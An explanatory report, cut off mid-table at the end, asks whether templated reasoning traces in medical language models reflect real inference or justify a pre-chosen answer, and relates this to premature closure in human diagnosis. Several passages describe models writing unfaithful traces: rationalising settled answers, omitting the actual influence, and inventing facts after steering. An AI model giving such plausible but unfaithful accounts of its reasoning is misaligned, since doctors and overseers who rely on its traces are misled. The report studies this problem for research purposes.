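# Do Templated Reasoning Traces Produce Real Inference or Justifications of an Answer Already Chosen?

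## What are templated reasoning traces, and what would make them faithful?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer, such as the working above the solution to an equation. The model produces it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Writing a trace tends to improve the model's answers to hard problems. Many people also take the trace for an explanation of the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chains of thought. About 22% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace is a true account of how the model got its answer, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

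Some developers also fix the form of the trace. In a templated trace the steps, and their order, are the same for every case. Medicine lends itself to this, because doctors already work through routines. The diagnostic template in *RPRO* (2025), a method for training medical models, goes from the key findings to their clinical significance and then to a list of alternative diagnoses with criteria for eliminating them. A simpler template might have four lines. Here it is for an invented patient, a 58-year-old man with chest pain:

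> Findings: sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to the back; much lower blood pressure in the left arm than in the right; normal heart tracing; normal oxygen level.
>
> Alternatives: a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection); a heart attack; a clot in the lung.
>
> Exclusions: the normal heart tracing counts against a heart attack, and the normal oxygen level against a clot.
>
> Conclusion: aortic dissection.

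A careful doctor could have written these lines while working out the diagnosis, but so could someone who had already seen the word "dissection" on the referral letter and was filling in a form. Similarly, a model that produces a templated trace may infer its answer from the steps, or it may settle on an answer first and write the steps to fit, which is post-hoc rationalisation.

### How models learn to write traces

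Developers use two main kinds of training, often one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs. At each position, training raises the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, given the question and the example so far. If a stronger "teacher" model wrote the examples, the process is called distillation and the model being trained is the student. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For questions with known answers, the score depends mostly on whether the final answer matches the known one.

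*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that went through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote 2,000 traces for the fine-tuning stage, and the formats the team compared included a fixed twelve-step reading of the image. The reinforcement stage used another 1,000 images. The simpler of the team's two scoring rules gave an attempt points for the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, provided that it had the right format, and deducted points if it was too short.

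Neither stage depends on how the model reached its answer. Fine-tuning gives the same credit for a token the model inferred as for one it filled in from habit. Under the scoring rule, a model that recognised the disease at once and then wrote respectable prose of the required length would get full marks. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) attribute post-hoc rationalisation to training that rewards an accurate answer whether or not the answer depends on the trace.

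The examples themselves may have the same flaw. Berger and colleagues gave Gemini the correct labels and told it to write "as if reasoning independently". This is reverse trace generation, which *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) contrasts with ordinary prompting, where the answer is supposed to come from the reasoning.

### Why steps can help without explaining anything

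The case for real inference starts from how these models compute. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token. That caps how many dependent steps a model can carry out in a single pass. To do more, it has to write something down and read it back. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this as a formula,

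S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(k) is the text after k tokens, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. They compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word every ten seconds and losing all memory in between. Whatever is on the board is all that the person has to go on.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that on some tasks no transformer, however it is trained, can exceed a certain accuracy without the content of its trace. One such task is multiplying a long sequence of permutations, which means working out the combined effect of many reshufflings of five objects. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each item solved sequences of every length tested, but they fell to chance when the trace was erased. When He and colleagues erased the traces of larger open models, accuracy on competition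 mathematics fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs that a transformer with no limit on its trace can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

These results apply only partly to diagnosis. The proofs concern tasks too deep for a single pass, and recognising a textbook illness from a tidy summary may not be one of them. The results also don't imply that a useful trace is honest, because He and colleagues note that their theorems do not require the trace to be faithful, or even readable. The person at the whiteboard might do several sums mentally before writing one result, or use a private code. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but adds ten to every number it writes down and subtracts ten when it reads the number back.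 The program needs the written numbers to compute the series, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about every one.

The same words can also come from a model that already has the answer. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained such a model. They first fine-tuned a model on 5,000 worked solutions for each of three puzzle tasks, then made a second version using the same solutions but adding a sentence with the correct answer to the end of each question. The second model learned to write out working for an answer it had been given. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) argues more generally that a trace gives a model extra steps and a lasting record, but that later computation may not use what the record contains.

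### Four different complaints about a trace

Someone who calls a trace "unfaithful" or "post-hoc" may mean any of these:

- the model settled its answer early;
- the trace did not cause the answer;
- the trace omits something that influenced the answer;
- the trace contains false statements.

They often occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The case of the patient with chest pain can illustrate each separately.

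Suppose the tearing pain and unequal blood pressures lead the model to dissection before it writes a word. If it had to answer at that point, it would say "dissection". The model then writes its four lines, all true and including those two findings, and takes its final answer from them. If an experimenter changed the lines to describe equal pressures and an abnormal heart tracing, the answer would change to a heart attack. The final answer therefore depends on the trace, even though the model had settled on dissection before writing it.

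Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found something close to this when they asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. They looked at answers the models had got right. Deleting the trace changed at most a fifth of these answers, which suggests that the models did not need it. Replacing the trace with one that contained a planted mistake changed more than half of them in every model. So a pre-committed answer, one that the model settled on before the trace began, can still change when the trace is misleading.

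Now suppose the model starts with no view and reaches a diagnosis of dissection only after the extra computation that writing allows, but this computation draws on the case notes and not on the wording of the lines. A row of dots of the same length would have worked as well. The model did not choose its answer in advance, and the trace reports the right findings accurately, but the content of the trace did not cause the answer. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to use such filler solved problems they had failed without it.

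As an example of omission, suppose the referral letter ends with "query dissection". Without that phrase, the model would have given the clot more weight and written a different line of exclusions. With it, the model writes four true lines, and the answer depends on them and was not settled until they were written. But the trace leaves out the letter, which was the deciding influence. Barez and colleagues describe a real omission in arithmetic. Researchers who examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size working alongside more exact addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

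Last, suppose that the notes record an abnormal heart tracing and the model misreads them. It writes "normal heart tracing", rules out a heart attack for that reason, and concludes dissection. The trace is faithful even though it misstates the patient's result, because it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

Fact-checking a trace is therefore a poor test of where the answer came from, and it can also miss traces that justify an answer already chosen. When Cox and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activations, some traces invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Fact-checking would catch these, but it would miss others that stated only true things and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

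### Faithful and plausible

A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues break this into four requirements: the steps must make a difference, the conclusion must depend on them, nothing important may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness fits awkwardly in the list, since they also grant that when a model reasons badly, a faithful trace would show it. They don't list timing, which seems right. An answer settled early is a reason to suspect that the trace had no effect on it, but showing this requires changing the trace and seeing what happens to the answer. Evidence that the trace did not cause the answer, or that it omits what did, counts directly against faithfulness.

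A trace is plausible if it reads as a convincing reason for the answer, whether or not it is faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the formal distinction to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and experimenters began applying it to language models' traces in 2023. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers who study fabricated content often use "faithful" differently, to mean that output sticks to the user's input. The misread heart tracing would be unfaithful in that sense but faithful in the sense used here.

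Templates make the distinction more pressing, because they raise plausibility almost by construction. A line headed "Exclusions" suggests that somebody excluded something.

### The parallel with premature closure

Doctors have long worried about a similar failure in their own reasoning and have two terms for it. Anchoring is giving too much weight to an early impression and adjusting too little to later evidence. Premature closure is accepting a conclusion before adequately gathering or weighing the evidence.

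AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, puts both under one heading, while the Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) separates them. The distinction is useful because a doctor who has anchored may go on ordering tests for days and explain away each result, whereas one who has ended the inquiry orders no more.

A clinician who settles on a diagnosis early can still write a full list of alternatives in the file afterwards. A model trained on templated traces may likewise settle on whatever illness the most striking detail suggests, then fill in the alternatives and exclusions to match. This hypothesis is about behaviour and does not assume that models think as people do, an assumption Barez and colleagues caution against. For it to hold, the model must settle on an answer early, and the later lines of the trace must no longer be able to change it.

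*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) already applies the term to language models, but uses it to mean giving an answer when it would be safer to ask, decline or refer the patient on. A model's trace could be faithful or rationalised whether or not the model makes this mistake.

The parallel may not hold for gathering evidence. On a ward, findings usually arrive one after another, as *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* points out, and a doctor who is satisfied too soon stops asking for them. Most medical tests of language models instead provide the whole case at the start, so the model has nothing left to ask for. Models can also stop short when they do have to ask. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical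 reasoning*, made 32 models request each item of data in blood-cancer cases, and the share of the available information that the models obtained fell from 57% in the first round to 26% in the last.

That limit is narrower than it seems, because people also settle on an answer early when all the evidence is in front of them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists the tendency to stop searching an image after finding one probable diagnosis, even though the whole image is available from the start. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, showed medical students every finding in a case, screen by screen. When the case opened with a striking detail that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, the students spent less time per word on the case, so they had stopped weighing the findings, or at least weighed them less.

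A model has no obvious equivalent of this sign. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation for each token of the case whether or not it has an answer, and the template requires it to fill in every line. Neither its response time nor the length of its trace would therefore reveal that it had already settled on a diagnosis. One can instead check whether the diagnosis would have changed if the line of exclusions had been different.

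## What does research on diagnostic error say about closing a case too early?

Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, gave three case summaries to physicians, residents (doctors in postgraduate training) and medical students, and asked them to write a complete, precise list of each patient's problems. Premature closure was frequent, and raters agreed well on where it had occurred. The physicians seemed as prone to it as the students.

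Later studies also found that experience gave little protection against premature closure. In *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) put inconsistent information in the middle of cases they gave to 75 participants, who included third-year students and second-year residents. Persistence and openness to switching diagnoses mattered, but level of training did not. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* covered 25 Australian doctors in their first year after graduating. Teamwork and leadership improved over the year, but the odds of premature closure did not fall significantly.

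In the early 2000s, researchers used the psychology of judgement to view the problem more broadly. In *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them*, Croskerry (2003) grouped failures of perception, failed mental shortcuts and biases as "cognitive dispositions to respond", a less accusatory term than "bias". He described a prevailing pessimism about improving how doctors think, but proposed strategies for doing so. Researchers have described more than 30 types of bias in medicine.

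Two years later, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, looked at how often such failures contributed to real mistakes. They collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine) from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths. The team read the records and interviewed the clinicians where possible. They judged seven cases to be nobody's fault and found 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Organisational problems contributed to 65% of the errors and cognitive problems to 74%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

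### Counting closures after the fact

Graber and colleagues studied only known errors, so their figures can't show how often doctors stop early and are still right. The Australian simulation gives some idea. Doctors treated a computerised mannequin while actors played the other staff, in scenarios such as a narcotic overdose and internal bleeding after bowel surgery. Two assessors who watched the videos found premature closure in 55 of the 70 sessions (78.6%) and anchoring in 53 (75.7%). The doctors still reached the right diagnosis in 57 sessions, typically in about four minutes, so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis.

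The simulation also linked anchoring to slower diagnosis and to premature closure. However, the assessors scored closure using two questionnaire items, one of which was about a tendency to "anchor on to salient feature early", so part of the link between anchoring and closure comes from the scoring.

Abdulmohdi (2026), in *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, likewise recorded biases whether or not the resulting decision was right, so the study's counts are not counts of mistakes. Among 23 final-year nursing students caring for a simulated patient who was getting worse, 24 of the 166 instances of bias were premature closure.

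Doctors who look back on their own errors often blame anchoring and premature closure too. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and say which of ten biases had contributed. The physicians chose about three biases per error, most often anchoring (60.0%) and premature closure (58.5%). But they already knew they had been wrong, and the form explained each bias before they answered. The survey is therefore better evidence of how doctors explain their mistakes than of what caused them.

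Outside reviewers may not do much better. Norman (2026) notes in *The stories the data can tell* that attempts have failed to show that reviewers agree on which biases are present in a case. Voytovich and colleagues found good agreement, but their raters were looking for one fault in one kind of document.

### Timing the reader

Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe closure as it happened. They compared two opposing predictions. A student who accepts a first diagnosis and stops considering others should finish the rest of the case faster, whereas a student undecided between two diagnoses should take longer.

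Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 short cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses, including appendicitis, aortic dissection and Addison's disease. Each case had three versions: one without a salient distracting finding (a striking detail that points to a wrong diagnosis), one that opened with it and one that ended with it. Each student saw every case once, four in each version, and the version of a given case varied between students.

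One case described a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen. He drank heavily and had spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, an enlarged liver with an irregular surface, shrunken testicles and abnormal liver tests. The correct diagnosis was cirrhosis. The distracting finding was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, with no recent follow-up, which could suggest, wrongly, that the cancer had come back.

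Two experts gave each answer 1 if it named the main diagnosis, 0.5 if it was partly right ("liver abnormality") and 0 otherwise. They also noted which wrong answers matched the distracting finding. The computer recorded the time spent on each screen, which the researchers divided by the number of words. The averages were:

| Distracting finding | Accuracy | Errors matching the finding | Seconds per word, whole case | History | Physical examination | Laboratory tests |
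| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.490 | 0.483 | 0.486 | 0.538 |
| At the start | 0.110 | 0.330 | 0.436 | 0.434 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| At the end | 0.168 | 0.302 | 0.463 | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.449 |

The students' accuracy fell by 59% when the finding came first and by 38% when it came last. Errors that matched the finding rose to 2.6 times their usual rate when it came first and 2.3 times when it came last. (The paper's text gives falls of 61% and 36% and a rise of "around 60%", which do not match the averages in its tables.) The finding drew students toward the diagnosis it suggested, whereas general confusion would have produced scattered mistakes.

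The reading times also fit premature closure, though less decisively. Students spent about 11% less time per word on the case when the finding came first than when there was no such finding. The largest drop, about 16%, was in the physical examination, which came after the opening. A student who had already settled on a diagnosis would be expected to start skimming there. Reading times for the laboratory section did not differ significantly among the three versions.

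Al Essa and colleagues caution that reading time cannot distinguish premature closure from confirmation bias, since a student might also read quickly when checking the later findings only for support for a first idea. The instructions may also have inflated the effect, because they asked students to imagine a busy emergency room and told them to "try to work as quickly as possible; the first impression is often correct." Another limitation is that the participants were students, although residents had shown similar losses of accuracy in earlier experiments with the same kind of case.

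The early and late versions contain the same facts, so any difference between them must come from where the distracting finding appears. Accuracy was lower when it came first, 0.110 against 0.168, but the difference was not significant, and the rates of matching errors were nearly the same. For reading time, the paper compares each version only with the one that had no distracting finding. The early version differed significantly from that one and the late version did not, but this does not establish that the early and late versions differ from each other. The late version's 0.463 seconds per word is exactly halfway between the other two times. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a striking detail can mislead students, but weaker evidence that it does so by making them stop early.

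### Bias, missing knowledge or reasonable inference?

Al Essa and colleagues see premature closure as a result of a doctor's confidence in an early, mistaken diagnosis, not as the cause of the errors. They blame the misleading information for that confidence and argue that a lack of knowledge makes people susceptible to it. They cite experiments by members of their own team in which biasing information had no effect on physicians who knew enough about the diseases, especially the findings that distinguish a disease from similar ones.

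Norman rejects two views of cognitive biases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that they are part of how human thinking works and that training does little to shift them. Many medical educators are more hopeful and teach students to recognise biases by name. Norman sees little evidence that this teaching reduces diagnostic errors. He agrees with Al Essa and colleagues that "premature closure" is a convenient label for the way someone arrives at a wrong diagnosis.

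He also offers an explanation they had not considered: the students may have been reasoning sensibly. The experimenters know that the prostate cancer is a distraction, but to the student it is one more fact about the patient, and a good diagnostician changes the odds when a new fact comes in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing this, says:

odds after the finding = odds before it × (chance of the finding in cirrhosis ÷ chance of the finding in recurrent cancer).

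Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the case makes cirrhosis four times as likely as recurrent cancer, and that a history of prostate cancer is eight times as common in patients with recurrent cancer as in those with cirrhosis. The history changes the odds from 4:1 in favour of cirrhosis to 2:1 in favour of recurrent cancer. Someone who calculated this correctly would give the wrong answer without any bias. It also wouldn't matter where the history appeared in the case, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

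Norman's account fits the errors well, because they clustered around the distracting diagnosis and the position of the finding in the case made little difference. It explains the reading times less well, although a rational reader who had become confident might also skim the remaining screens. Norman reports that an AI-run calculation on the cirrhosis case supported his account, but he gives no probabilities, and one case out of 12 is a weak test.

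Even if the students' method was sound, their probabilities may have been wrong. The lawyer's irregular liver, shrunken testicles and spider-shaped vessels all point towards cirrhosis, and a student who doesn't know how strongly will give the old cancer too much weight. The Bayesian account is therefore compatible with the view that knowledge protects people, since knowledge would do so by supplying better probabilities.

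Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. Graber and colleagues seldom found it to be a cause of the errors they reviewed. In the Australian simulation, all the doctors knew how the four conditions present, though many had gaps in their knowledge of treatment. O'Sullivan and Schofield wrote ten cases for *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), designed to trigger biases without requiring advanced knowledge. Their participants, mostly qualified doctors, got only about three right on average.

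Lack of knowledge seems to play a larger part in beginners' errors. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, 88 students in Munich got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong, and the researchers sorted the mistakes into faulty knowledge and faulty processing of information. One student noticed that a blood culture contained acid-resistant rods, could not remember which organism stains that way, and wrote "infection" when the answer was tuberculosis. Keeping an open mind would not have supplied the missing fact. The residents surveyed by Watari and colleagues also cited a lack of knowledge and experience more than bias, even though the form asked respondents to divide the blame among situation, data-gathering and bias, with no separate category for knowledge.

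The two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to. An internist who misses an aortic dissection has heard of the condition, so a reviewer has no reason to record a gap in knowledge. In the bias experiments, physicians were protected by the narrower knowledge of which findings distinguish one disease from another. A reviewer would have trouble telling from a medical record whether the doctor had this knowledge.

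### Do fixed procedures protect clinicians?

The explanations imply different remedies. Any procedure that keeps doctors thinking should help if they go wrong by stopping too soon, but if they go wrong because they lack knowledge, a procedure should help mainly when it provides that knowledge.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that comes close to separating these possibilities. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they watched a short video and then chose from 30 tests in any order. A control group gave only a diagnosis at the end. A second group had to list and rank every diagnosis they considered before choosing one. A third group received the same instruction and a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses, which included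 the right one for three of the patients and omitted it for the other three. The researchers warned this group that the list might not contain the answer.

| Condition | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Final accuracy | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | no list | 0.49 | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Writing down alternatives | 0.69 | 0.53 | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
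| Checklist without the right diagnosis | 0.66 | 0.43 | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.75 | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

Writing down alternatives made no significant difference to accuracy. The checklist greatly improved accuracy when it included the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than in the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the procedures changed how many tests the students ordered.

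The table also shows that considering the right diagnosis does not guarantee choosing it. Students who wrote their own lists included the right diagnosis 69% of the time but chose it only 53% of the time, so in at least 16% of cases they listed it and chose another. Working through a list may also make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, Kämmer and colleagues found that confidence rose by about ten points with either checklist, including the one that left out the right diagnosis and did not improve accuracy.

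O'Sullivan and Schofield found a similar gap between how a procedure feels and what it achieves. Their checklist, SLOW, had four prompts: are you *sure*; *look* for what is lacking and how things link together; consider the *opposite*; and consider the *worst* case. In an online trial, half the participants had to complete it after every case. They averaged 2.8 correct diagnoses out of ten, against 3.1 in the control group, but the difference was not significant. They did not take significantly longer either. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether some participants had just clicked through the boxes.

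This null result is weak because the trial needed about 168 participants and got only 76 usable sets of answers. Most recruits gave up after a question or two. O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 students and doctors as they thought aloud about the cases, most of them using the tool, and SLOW looked better in these interviews. People seldom changed their answers, but they did so somewhat more often when the prompts made them go back over the case. Some who kept a wrong diagnosis still made a safer plan for the patient, a benefit that a trial scoring only the diagnosis would miss.

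Extra time does not seem to reduce diagnostic errors. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, a group allowed 30 minutes made slightly more errors than a group allowed 15, but the difference was not significant. A checklist of possible diagnoses made no significant difference either. In Abdulmohdi's simulation, nursing students showed biases in both their quick pattern recognition and the more deliberate reasoning that is supposed to catch the mistakes of intuition.

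In structured reflection, the doctor typically gives a first diagnosis, lists alternatives, and writes down the evidence for and against each before deciding. Studies of this method have had mixed results. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed the research and concluded that guided reflection consistently helped. But in a later trial, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose cases from first impressions or with a short or long form of guided reflection, and neither form improved accuracy.

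Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in who is reflecting. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases and medical students less accurate. In another experiment, reflection counteracted residents' bias toward diagnoses they had recently encountered. This pattern makes sense if reflection helps people use what they know, since someone who cannot say which findings count against a diagnosis gains little from a line for listing them. However, the review notes that the residents may simply have benefited from extra time with the case.

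A clinician may also reflect when told to and then stop doing it without the instruction. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes residents in general practice who learned the procedure by studying worked examples and then explaining the steps on video. When they diagnosed new cases one to three weeks later, without a reminder, they did no better than a group that had only practised diagnosing, and they mentioned contradictory evidence no more often. The residents may have been reflecting already, because the cases were hard enough to prompt it.

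*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) pooled 26 studies and estimated small improvements in accuracy. A procedure seems to help when it supplies a specific possibility, or when someone who knows the subject uses it to check a diagnosis. A general instruction to consider alternatives does much less. In Berlin, the checklist helped students when it included the correct diagnosis. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes two Canadian cardiology studies in which checklists improved accuracy. In one, experts used the checklist to verify a diagnosis; in the other, it covered the examination of the heart. A checklist of symptoms did no better than usual care.

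The trials by Kämmer, O'Sullivan and Lambe and their colleagues don't show whether the order of the steps matters. They compared having a procedure with not having one, and none gave people the same steps in a different order. The Berlin checklist was in alphabetical order, and the SLOW prompts follow the spelling of the word.

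## What happens when traces are written with the answer already known?

In the trials of checklists and guided reflection, researchers gave people a procedure and left them to find the diagnosis. Developers who need training traces often give a teacher model the answer instead and ask for the steps, as Berger and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

Reverse trace generation is attractive because answers are plentiful and worked reasoning is scarce. Exam papers come with answer keys and X-rays with reports, but few people write down how they reached their answers. A developer could instead use rejection sampling, letting the teacher attempt each question without seeing the answer and keeping only the traces that end correctly. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoTranslator* that this takes a lot of compute when the questions are hard. A teacher that solves a problem one time in 20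 needs 20 attempts on average to produce one usable trace, and a problem it never solves yields none. If the prompt includes the answer, one attempt is usually enough.

In *STaR*, an influential early version, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a small model attempt questions, fine-tuned it on the traces that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. The model could learn nothing from questions it kept getting wrong, so for those they added the answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a trace that led to it, a step they called rationalisation. One example in the prompt asked where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. They left the hint out of the training data, so the model learned from each trace as if it had found the answer unaided. On a test of common sense, the model scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30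 times its size.

### What the student inherits

The teacher writes a trace R given the question Q and the answer A, so its traces come from the distribution P(R | Q, A), but the student has to produce traces without the answer, from P(R | Q). In the case of the man with tearing chest pain, a teacher that has been given the answer "dissection" can go straight to the difference in blood pressure between his arms, because the answer indicates that this finding matters. A student that copies the teacher learns to go straight to a finding without learning how to tell which one matters.

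Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much seeing a solution changes a model's reasoning traces. They took 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at most half the time, had the model write traces with and without a full correct solution in the prompt, and counted ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". Traces written without the solution averaged 182.5 of these words, and traces written with it averaged 8.8. The traces written with the solution were also much shorter, but they still had fewer of these words per thousand tokens, about 5 compared with 14.

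Kim and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on 800 correct traces of each kind and tested it on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. The model scored 37.9% before this training, 40.0% after training on unaided traces, and 12.7% after training on guided ones.

A full solution reveals far more than a diagnosis does, and when Kim and colleagues showed the teacher only the short final write-up, the words of doubt mostly came back. But showing the teacher only the answer can also do damage. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. The model wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the answer and a request to reach it. The researchers kept only traces that reached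 the correct answer and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

| Training traces | MATH-500 (competition problems) | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the problem alone | 95.1% | 71.7% |
| Written towards a visible answer | 78.9% | 44.4% |

The model had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so training on the first set did no harm, while training on the second did a lot of harm. Checking the final answers could not have caught the problem, since every trace in both sets was correct.

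Most of the damage came from asking the teacher to reach the answer. When Lee and colleagues left the answer visible but told the teacher to derive the solution first and state the answer only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. With either of two neutral instructions, the loss was about one point. The worst traces stated the answer within the first fifth of the text, and a student trained only on these scored 64.2%. When they deleted the line in each trace that first gave the answer, about 1.4% of the text, the student scored 88.8%.

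The student trained on traces written with the answer shown picked up the habit of naming its final answer early. On test problems that didn't show the answer, it did so in 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the other student. It also wrote longer traces and more often ran out of space before giving an answer. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students whose teacher had extra information wrote phrases like "the given solution", even though the students saw only the question.

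Lee and colleagues also tested the STaR recipe and found that adding hinted traces for the problems Qwen3-8B had failed lowered its score from 95.2% to 91.2%. Hinted traces helped a weak model in 2022, but they can evidently hurt a strong one by weakening its better reasoning habits.

Training on reverse traces caused no measurable loss of accuracy on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because such questions require little derivation. Choosing a diagnosis from a short list may be more like these tests than like competition mathematics. If so, a student model in medicine could learn from reverse traces without losing accuracy, though its own traces might still be rationalisations.

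### Three measures of answer dependence

Student accuracy is therefore an indirect measure of how much a visible answer shaped the traces. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues define three measures that apply to the traces themselves. They call this influence anchoring; this report calls it answer dependence. The answers in their experiments are full written replies to chatbot users' questions, rather than numbers or diagnoses.

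The simplest is word overlap, the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace. Words already in the question don't count, and rarer words count for more:

overlap = Σ weight(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) ÷ Σ weight(w) × count of w in A

If an answer has four distinctive words of equal weight, each used once, and the trace uses one of them, the overlap is 0.25. A teacher can lower this figure just by choosing synonyms.

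Another measure concerns the process of writing. Entropy, written H, expresses how unsure a model is about the next token: 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, 2 bits if four are. Peng and colleagues calculate the entropy at a point t in the trace with and without the answer in view, and average the difference over the trace:

entropy reduction = average over t of [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)]

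Suppose a model that has seen only the question and the trace so far assigns equal probability to four continuations, and that showing it the answer leaves two equally likely ones. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. A large average reduction in entropy means that the answer influenced the text throughout, even if none of the answer's words appear. To save computation, the team measured the entropy at five points in each trace.

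The remaining measure asks how much the trace gives away about the answer. A model's surprise at a text is the average of −log₂(probability) over its tokens, so a token with a probability of one in four has a surprise of 2 bits. The measure is the share of this surprise that the trace removes:

surprise removed = (surprise at A given Q − surprise at A given Q and R) ÷ surprise at A given Q

Negative results count as zero. If the answer averages 2 bits of surprise per token when the model has read only the question, and 0.5 bits when it has also read the trace, the result is (2 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. In this example, the trace raises the probability of a typical answer token from 1 in 4 to about 7 in 10.

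Real values were much lower than in this example. Ordinary reverse traces removed about 5.8% of the surprise, which would take 2 bits down to 1.88. Traces written without the answer removed about 0.3%.

That gap is informative because a chatbot question has many acceptable replies, and a trace written without seeing the chosen reply will usually lead to a different one. The measure would be harder to interpret for a diagnosis or a question with a single right answer. Sound reasoning should make its conclusion easy to predict, so a high score could mean either that the teacher reasoned well or that it worked backwards from the answer.

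### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to forbid the teacher to let the answer show. Berger and colleagues' instruction to write "as if reasoning independently" was a mild version of this. Peng and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter teacher not to state or hint at the answer in its trace. In a harsher version, they warned that it would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. They compared 5,000 traces of each kind with ordinary reverse traces and with traces from their own method, which starts from a skeleton of abstract steps:

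| How the teacher wrote | Word overlap | Entropy reduction | Surprise removed | Traces in the low-dependence zone |
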